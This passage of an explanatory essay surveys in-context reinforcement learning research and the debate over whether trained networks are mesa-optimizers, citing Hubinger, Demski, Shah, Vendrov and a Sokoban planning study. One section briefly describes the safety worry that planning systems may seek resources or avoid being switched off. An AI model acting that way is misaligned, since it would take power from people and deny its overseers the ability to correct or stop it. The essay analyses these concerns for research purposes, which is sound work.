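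A second reason is that the current state may already contain the necessary information. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, studied a grid world in which a hidden wind pushes the agent around. They calculated how much knowing the wind would improve predictions of the agent's next position. The improvement is 0.87 nats (a unit of information) if every position is equally common regardless of the wind, but only 0.08 nats for an agent that moves at random.

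There are two causes. The agent spends much of its time against walls, where the wind has less effect. More importantly, its position is evidence of the wind's direction, since an agent in the eastern half of the grid has probably been blown there. The same thing happened in a world with a hidden attracting force, where the improvement fell from 1.01 to 0.11. When the researchers erased this evidence by moving the agent to a random place every ten steps, the figure for the wind rose to 0.41.

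Smirnov and colleagues studied one-step-ahead predictions under random actions and did not test trained agents, so their result doesn't show that the Vintix tests were too easy. It does show that changing a physical parameter isn't enough to make a test of in-context learning. Researchers could check whether a model relies on its context by regularly erasing it and seeing whether the model's score drops. The first Vintix improved more slowly under altered physics, which suggests that its context mattered there. But Vintix II nearly matched the demonstrators in the first episode of its MuJoCo training tasks, which leaves little for the context to add.

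### Would more varied training help?

If models fail at new tasks because they have trained on too few, training on more tasks should help. Even in the simple Dark Key-to-Door environment, algorithm distillation worked best with more than a thousand training tasks. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) therefore built *XLand-100B*, a data set of learning histories from 28,876 grid-world tasks, with about 100 billion steps. Collecting it took 50,000 GPU hours.

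The tasks are also harder than finding a goal. Each has up to nine hidden rules, such as one that replaces two adjacent objects with a new one. To reach its goal, an agent may have to trigger several rules in the right order. Nikulin and colleagues tested common methods on these data and found that the methods struggle with new and diverse tasks.

So the number of tasks can't be the only obstacle, and the learning histories may be part of the problem. On the hardest tasks, a conventional agent trained from scratch never found a reward, so the researchers first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks with the rules visible and then used it as the starting point for each history. These histories therefore begin with an agent that already knows a lot, and a model that imitates them may learn little about how to search for rewards without prior knowledge.

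DeepMind had more success with AdA, a 2023 transformer agent that inspired these grid worlds. DeepMind trained it on reward instead of imitation, across an enormous range of tasks in a 3D world with hidden rules, and it adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did. This is the strongest result for new tasks in a known domain. It fits the earlier finding that reward-based training can produce exploration that imitation does not. But AdA also differed from the other models in scale and in how its designers chose the training tasks, so it's unclear which difference mattered most. All its tasks took place in one world with the same controls.

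Another approach is to generate the training environments at random. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes OmniRL, an agent trained on a vast number of artificial environments with random rewards and random rules for moving between states. It can't rely on a familiar layout, so it has more need of a general method. However, it only handles environments with a limited set of states and actions, which excludes most robots.

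*ICR-RL* does not train on reinforcement learning data. It turns reinforcement learning into a series of regression problems and gives them to an existing model that does regression in context. This allows continuous actions and avoids having to choose training environments. But the designers wrote the step from regression to reinforcement learning themselves, so the method provides little evidence about whether a model can learn that step through training.

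### New actions and new domains

The Vintix models can't be tested on new domains. Tasks with the same format of observations and actions form a group, and all groups share one transformer. Each group has its own encoder, a small network that converts observations into vectors for the transformer, and its own decoder, which converts the transformer's output into actions. A task with a new format has no encoder or decoder, so the model can't attempt it.

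One of the five new tasks for the pair of robot hands had a format that did not occur in training, and Polubarov and colleagues gave the model a score of zero for it. (The average in the table above covers the other four.) When choosing control problems for testing, they preferred those that shared a format with a training problem. The results therefore show how much variety a single model can learn from ten training domains, but they don't show whether it can transfer to an eleventh, which the paper names as an open problem.

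Separate encoders also make known domains easier. Many of the MuJoCo machines have different joints and sensors, so the choice of encoder alone can identify the machine, and the model doesn't have to infer it from experience. This may be why the model did so well on MuJoCo from the first episode.

A transformer can handle a new set of actions if its output isn't tied to a fixed list. In 2024 Sinii and colleagues removed the usual output layer from an algorithm distillation model. They represented each action by a random vector and changed these vectors during training. The model outputs a vector, which is matched to the most similar action. Because the vector for "left" differs from one task to the next, the model must infer from context what each action does. The trained model could handle action sets of a different size, order and meaning. They tested it on bandits and a grid world, where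 actions are few and their effects are easy to see.

Kirsch and colleagues applied a related idea to robots in 2023. They multiplied the observations and actions in their training data by random matrices, which scrambled the meaning of every number and turned one task into many. The resulting transformers could learn in context on simulated control problems absent from training, such as balancing a pole on a cart. This test comes closer to a new domain than anything in the Vintix tests, although all the problems still involved simulated control with continuous observations and actions.

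Both studies deliberately remove regularities that a model could otherwise memorise, so the model has to rely on its context, as in the regression experiments. It therefore starts every task with less prior information and should need more experience than a model that has already learned what the action "left" does.

### Limited memory and changing worlds

An agent that learns in context can only use what fits into its context. Vintix II's context holds 4,096 steps. An episode with the robot arm lasts 100 steps, so about 40 fit. An episode in the energy domain averages about 730 steps, so only five or six fit. Polubarov and colleagues had divided the year into month-long episodes, partly so that several would fit.

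Losing the oldest steps wastes information in a stable environment but can help in a changing one. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys work on environments whose rewards, dynamics or controls change while the agent is acting. Old experience may then be inaccurate, though it may become accurate again if the earlier conditions return.

Suppose arm A of a bandit has given a reward in 72 of 90 pulls, and arm B is known to give one half of the time. Arm A then stops giving rewards. An agent that compares overall averages will pull arm A another 55 times before switching, because after 54 of those pulls arm A's average is still 50% (72 of 144). An agent that remembers only its last 20 pulls of arm A would switch after about 8, but its short memory makes its estimates less reliable while the reward rates stay the same.

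Vintix II would probably be slow to adapt to such a change. Its training shuffles the steps in the context, and its designers removed positional information, because order doesn't matter when the task stays the same. The model can therefore hardly distinguish recent steps from old ones, and outdated steps keep affecting its actions until they drop out of the context. Algorithm distillation keeps the order, so a distilled model could in principle learn to give more weight to recent steps, but only if its training data contain such changes.

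Run and Ding argue that good average rewards and success on held-out tasks don't show that an agent can adapt to change. They recommend changing the environment partway through a test, then measuring how quickly the agent recovers and whether it can reuse old experience when the earlier conditions return.

### Learning when mistakes are costly

Learning by trial and error is a problem when errors do harm. Kwon and colleagues study agents that receive costs as well as rewards, for example for hitting an obstacle or exceeding a hidden speed limit, and have a budget for the total cost of each episode. An agent that starts with an empty context doesn't know where the obstacles are or what the speed limit is, so it has to risk incurring some costs to find out.

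In earlier tests, algorithm distillation from a safety-conscious learning algorithm often failed in such environments. The distilled model rarely reached the goal when it steered a simulated car, and it earned negative total reward in every episode with two running robots. Kwon and colleagues replaced the source algorithm with a hand-designed teacher. The teacher searches cautiously, taking more risks when more of the budget is left. After its first reward or first cost, it switches to an expert policy that uses what the teacher has found.

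A model trained on the teacher's records adapted to new tasks. Kwon and colleagues also tested a version with an extra safeguard that makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely and becomes stricter after an episode goes over budget.

| Environment | Episodes over budget | Episodes over budget with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a point to a hidden goal | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Steering a car to a hidden goal | 20.7% | 16.4% |
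| Two-legged running robot (HalfCheetah) | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Four-legged running robot (Ant) | 35.6% | 18.4% |

The safeguard reduced the average cost in all five environments, but in four of them the agent earned less reward by the end. With the four-legged robot, it roughly halved the number of episodes over budget, but the episodes that still went over did so by about 12 on average instead of 6. Success rates were also modest, with the unprotected model reaching the goal in about 17% of late episodes with the point and 49% with the car.

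This progress came mostly from better examples and an outside safeguard, so it is weak evidence that transformers can learn a general method for safe exploration. The teacher needs a different search procedure, expert and switching rule for each environment, so its designers had to know in advance what kinds of hidden goals and dangers to expect. The safeguard follows a fixed formula that Kwon and colleagues wrote, so that part of the adaptation doesn't come from the model's context.

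### Language models that learn from rewards

Language models do not need separate encoders, because all tasks that can be described in text have the same format. Researchers can therefore apply them to new tasks and domains without changing the network.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested whether such models can improve from rewards alone. They gave a model a problem, scored its answer with a number, and then asked again with all earlier answers and scores in the prompt. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Others were creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition mathematics. The answers improved as the record of answers and scores grew, and they improved more than with two established methods in which a model criticises its own work in words.

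Removing the scores or shortening the record lowered performance, which is good evidence that the models used the rewards and did not just benefit from more attempts. But in one version, the prompts alternated between instructions to try something different from all earlier answers and instructions to build on the highest-scoring ones. These instructions supplied the strategy for exploring, which in-context reinforcement learners are supposed to work out for themselves. In another version, the model chose between the two, though the prompt still named the options. In the Game of 24 and the writing task, the scores also came from the model's own judgement, so they added no information from outside.

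Bandits show more clearly how well a model explores, because they leave little room for background knowledge. In 2024 Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many prompts. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it wrote out its reasoning and the prompt already summarised the results for each arm. Song and colleagues also describe language models as uncompetitive with standard bandit algorithms. These results come from models that are now well behind the best, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

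*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model directly for in-context reinforcement learning, using reward across several episodes, as in RL². It trains the model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on different ones, such as Mastermind and mazes. This is a much larger change than a new goal in a familiar room, because the model can't simply reuse a Blackjack strategy in Mastermind.

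AI models have improved quickly at unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. At release, people could solve all of the games, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

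These scores show that agents built on language models can now work out unfamiliar environments by trial and error, but not that a learning algorithm like those in the small transformers is responsible. An agent that reasons in text can write down a guess about the rules, plan an action to test it, and read its own notes before the next move. Each word it writes takes another forward pass, so its method can have far more steps than would fit in the network's layers. The model was also trained on text about reinforcement learning, the scientific method and thousands of games, so it can follow a procedure that people invented and described. A small transformer trained on numbers has no such descriptions, so any procedure it uses has to come from its training on the task.

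The set-up around the model can also matter. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by 30 percentage points, and some of the apparent learning may depend on how the surrounding software stores and presents earlier moves.

Researchers can read a model's written reasoning, but it may leave out part of what the model computes. To find out how much learning happens in the forward pass itself, they could forbid notes and written reasoning, make the model choose each action immediately, and check whether it still improves with experience. If it did, they would still have to examine the model's internals to find out how it learns, as Demircan and colleagues did with Llama.

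## Do these models count as optimizers?

The regression transformers count as optimizers on a loose reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but not on a strict one. The definition requires a search and an explicitly represented objective, and people who accept the same experimental results disagree about whether the networks have either. In-context reinforcement learners are harder to classify because nobody knows what most of them compute.

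### Does the network represent its loss?

Von Oswald and colleagues called their trained transformers mesa-optimizers. The researcher davidad agreed, calling the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice" in the discussion of the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. The layers carry out a standard optimization algorithm that lowers a specific loss, the squared error on the examples in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary training as an optimizer, and it would be odd to exclude the same algorithm because it runs inside a network.

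The writer nostalgebraist objected that these transformers don't represent the loss anywhere. Some programs can take the derivative of any function they receive. Others compute one fixed function that happens to be the derivative of something, and nostalgebraist puts the transformers in this group. Their weights multiply errors by inputs, which is the right step for squared error, and they can't be given a different loss to minimize. Nostalgebraist argues that without some requirement like representing the loss, the word "optimizer" is vacuous, because for any program one can invent a function that it maximizes by doing whatever it does.

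Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about bottle caps, which perfectly "optimize" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Von Oswald and colleagues, however, started from the squared error rather than inventing an objective to fit what the transformers did. They used it to work out a set of weights by hand, and training then produced matching weights in the single linear layer.

Nostalgebraist is right that the step is hard-coded. In the construction, the tokens hold the remaining errors, but no layer squares and sums them to compute the loss. Many ordinary programs also hard-code the step and never compute the loss. For example, a program can fit a line by repeating w ← w − η(wx − y)x. Most people would call that program an optimizer, so a definition that excludes it is much narrower than normal usage.

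### Pointing the network at another objective

The prompt already changes the objective to some extent, because different examples give a different squared error. This covers more than fitting lines to data. Suppose someone wants to heat one room to 22 degrees and the next to 18, while keeping the two temperatures a and b close together. One way to balance these aims is to minimise

(a − 22)² + (b − 18)² + (a − b)²

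This is the squared error of a regression problem with three examples, whose inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) and whose targets are 22, 18 and 0. A network that ran enough accurate gradient steps on them would output about 20.7 for the query (1, 0) and about 19.3 for (0, 1), which are the best temperatures. In principle, examples can express any bowl-shaped quadratic function in this way, but a trained network would minimize only those that suit its fixed step size.

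Other kinds of loss are out of reach. Suppose three examples all have the input 1, and their targets are 2, 2 and 8. The best coefficient depends on the loss:

| Loss | Best coefficient | What a step from 3 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | The size and sign of every error |
| Absolute error | 2 | Only the sign of every error |
| Largest single error | 5 | Only the worst error |

A network that has learned the squared-error step will move towards 4 whatever the user wants.

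One reply to nostalgebraist is that retargetability comes in degrees. A transformer that could minimise any of these three losses, depending on a word in the prompt, would be more flexible than the real networks. It might contain three hard-coded steps and a switch between them, in which case each step would still be a fixed function on nostalgebraist's argument. Or it might have one general update procedure and a separate component that determines how much each error counts.

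The two designs would behave identically on the three losses, so switching between losses on request isn't enough to show that a network represents its objective separately from its procedure. Researchers could tell the designs apart by trying to add a fourth loss, such as one that penalises overestimates more than underestimates. The second design would only need a change to the component that weighs the errors, while the first would need a whole new step. But there is no obvious point at which replacing parts of a circuit stops being retargeting and becomes building a new circuit.

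### Fitting a line is not seeking power

Even if the regression networks are optimizers, they are very different from the systems that worry AI safety researchers. One worry is power-seeking. A system that plans how to achieve a goal in the world may try to gain resources or avoid being switched off, because both would help with almost any goal.

When a network fits a line, its candidates are lists of coefficients, and their quality depends only on the numbers in the prompt. Gaining money or avoiding shutdown wouldn't lower the squared error, and the network has no model of the world in which it could represent either. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world", and those of line-fitting networks don't.

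These models don't take into account the consequences of their outputs in the world, but neither does ordinary gradient descent, so this isn't a good reason to deny that they are optimizers. The result should change the mind of anyone who thought that neural networks couldn't contain an optimizer. But because these models ignore consequences, it provides little evidence about whether networks will contain dangerous optimizers.

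Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish mesa-optimization, in which a model optimizes because it helps with some other task, from meta-optimization, in which the task itself is optimization. Regression from examples is close to an optimization task, so the regression networks are a doubtful example of mesa-optimization. The next-token models are a better example, because their task was only to predict the next observation.

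### Search and control

Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try many candidates and discard the bad ones, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, acts in the world as it runs, and every action matters because it can't go back and try a different one.

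Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but leaves out control. Demski questioned this choice because a controller can be powerful without searching. A plant, for example, responds to its surroundings in complicated ways without comparing plans. Selection and control can also be nested. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back its moves in a real game, but it chooses each move by searching through possible continuations.

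In 2020 Demski applied the distinction to trained models, calling the two kinds mesa-search and mesa-control. The regression networks are closer to mesa-search, because their intermediate estimates have no effect outside the network. But the networks go through very few candidates, and a single linear layer takes only one step from a fixed starting point.

In-context reinforcement learners are at least controllers. Demski classes even the bandit problem as control, because the agent actually receives the reward from every arm it tries. An agent in Dark Room that returns to wherever it last found a reward would be not much more sophisticated than a thermostat. An agent could also run a search internally, as the chess program does. Wang and colleagues' network behaved like a planner on their two-stage task, but they acknowledged that the behavior could have other explanations.

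Demski considered learned reinforcement learning a significant counterexample to the idea that mesa-controllers are less dangerous because they don't work out strategies from a model of the world. He reasoned that an agent that keeps learning can adapt to new situations and behave in ways its designers didn't expect. If so, we can't infer much about an agent's safety from classifying it as a controller.

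### The dispute of 2020

Demski was responding to an argument about work by Matt Botvinick's group at DeepMind. In a 2018 paper that built on Wang and colleagues' reward-trained networks, the group reported that a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks had developed a second reinforcement learning algorithm. The network continued to improve with its weights frozen. Like people, it learned faster when the reward probabilities in a bandit task changed often than when they were stable.

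A popular forum post in 2020 presented this as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization, and as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that nobody who knew basic reinforcement learning theory should be surprised, because the best policy for an unfamiliar bandit has to keep track of past rewards, and training finds good policies. Shah compared this to a network that plays the video game Pong and moves according to where the ball is, since both policies depend on what the agent has observed.

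Shah didn't mind calling the result a learned learning algorithm. But Shah objected to treating it as evidence of mesa-optimization in the sense of an internal search, because the paper described only behaviour, and a policy can behave well without searching. Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization, agreed that the result was neither new nor evidence about the network's internal structure.

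The post's author replied that OpenAI's researchers had described similar networks of their own in much the same way, and that it was hard to imagine an agent finding its way through new mazes without something like a search. Shah answered that under such a broad definition, any generally intelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning would count as searching, so the observation couldn't be evidence for or against mesa-optimization.

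Hubinger also explained why some kind of learning has to happen inside such a model. Training can use a reward only after the agent has acted. If acting well in a new task requires information that the agent picks up along the way, the policy itself has to use that information. The argument is sound for such tasks, but it doesn't establish what form the learning takes.

Demski used the weather to show how gradual the difference between applying a fixed rule and learning can be. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a model that predicts a second rainy day is only applying a fixed rule. If longer rainy spells are more likely to continue, the model's forecasts improve as a spell goes on, which looks a little like learning. If the patterns themselves keep changing, a good forecaster has to work out the current pattern from recent days, which makes it hard to distinguish from a learning algorithm.

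Shah and Hubinger were right about the evidence available in 2020. Later work on temporal-difference learning supplied part of the missing evidence by identifying an update rule in the weights, though only in small transformers that estimate values.

### Does training favour inner search?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, give two main reasons to expect that training will produce models that search.

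The first is diversity. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose the training procedure can supply P bits in total and the environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a model that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits. The procedure spreads the rest over all the situations, so each one gets

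(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and a 10-bit search uses 500 of it. With 10 kinds of situation (N = 10), a model without search gets 100 bits per situation and a model with search gets 60. With N = 100, the model without search gets 10 bits and the model with search gets 15. The model with search gets more bits per situation once N exceeds 50, because it can apply its full search to every kind of situation.

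The regression experiments are partly consistent with this, because increasing the number of tasks favoured the general solution over the memorised one. But the calculation leaves out general methods that do not search, such as the exact formula for least squares, which works for every new task without comparing candidate solutions.

The second reason is compression. Training tends to favour simple models, and a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behaviour. For example, a program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of directions through one huge maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that strong enough pressure for short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze solver even if training contained only one maze. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites both arguments as reasons to expect mesa-optimization in capable systems, and *Deep Learning for Physicists*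 (2026) applies the diversity argument to next-word prediction too.

Ivan Vendrov disputed the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022). Short programs can be very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is one of the shortest sorting programs, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Gradient descent trains a network of fixed size, which can do only a limited amount of computation in each forward pass. Computation used for search can't be used for a better direct policy, so Vendrov expects training to find collections of heuristics more often. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves noted that a penalty on running time would discourage mesa-optimizers.

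Vendrov uses "search" to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. Gradient descent normally qualifies, but Vendrov wouldn't call a network that takes five gradient steps over a billion parameters very search-like, because most of the work goes into setting up the starting point and the error signal. This standard would also exclude most of the regression transformers, which take only a few steps.

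John Wentworth uses a broader definition in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He defines a general-purpose search as one that takes any problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it, whatever method it uses. Such a search can call itself on parts of a problem, for example by finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento first when planning one from Los Angeles to Seattle. It can also reuse rules of thumb, such as heading in roughly the right direction, for many different destinations. Wentworth argues that both kinds of reuse make a retargetable search worth learning.

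Vendrov conceded that the reusable rules of thumb were a strong argument, but thought that calling the same search repeatedly would mainly help recurrent networks, which can run the same weights many times. Vendrov still rejected the compression argument, arguing that training favours small weights, which aren't the same as short descriptions. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, thought the broad definition went too far because it might include solving least squares by inverting a matrix. *Searching for Search* (2022) concludes that researchers don't really know what "search" is.

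The limit on computation is also less strict for language models that write out their reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues listed the ability to store and recall intermediate results as favouring mesa-optimizers.

### A network that learned to plan

The best example of learned search so far comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a recurrent network trained on reward, without built-in planning or a model of the game. They counted its behaviour as planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them to choose actions.

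Linear probes could predict from the network's activations which way it would later push a box off each square. The probes showed the network building routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, and abandoning routes that turned out to be blocked. Altering these internal plans changed the network's actions accordingly.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the algorithm to the weights of a similar network. The network stores its plans in 59 of its 96 channels, which are grids of numbers laid over the board. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Some weights extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and remove its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.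 The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4.

This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce a search over plans. It also fits Vendrov's exceptions, because the network is recurrent and every puzzle has a new layout with few shortcuts to memorise. However, the network isn't a transformer, and its planning doesn't involve learning a new task from context.

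### Which criteria does each kind of model meet?

The answer to whether a model is an optimizer depends on which of these criteria matter:

| Kind of model | Improves a candidate repeatedly | Objective found inside | Accepts new objectives | Predicts effects of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer, regression | No, one step | Errors, but no loss | Other squared errors | No |
| Several linear layers, regression | Yes | Errors, but no loss | Other squared errors | No |
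| Next-token models of number sequences | Probably | No separate loss found | Regression, with mistakes | No |
| Small transformers that estimate values | Yes | TD errors, but no loss | New rewards | Predicts rewards, doesn't choose actions |
| In-context reinforcement learning agents | Unknown | Unknown | New goals in familiar tasks | Unknown |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Target squares | New target positions | Yes, within the game |

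Nostalgebraist's standard requires an optimizer to accept an arbitrary objective, and none of these models has been shown to do that. The Sokoban network comes closest to the example of an optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019, a network that predicts the outcomes of possible plans and looks for good ones.

The gaps for in-context reinforcement learning agents matter most, since these agents both learn and act. Bush and colleagues' procedure could help fill them. Researchers could look for representations of future actions inside a distilled or reward-trained agent, check whether the agent revises them before acting, and alter them to see whether its behaviour changes to match.
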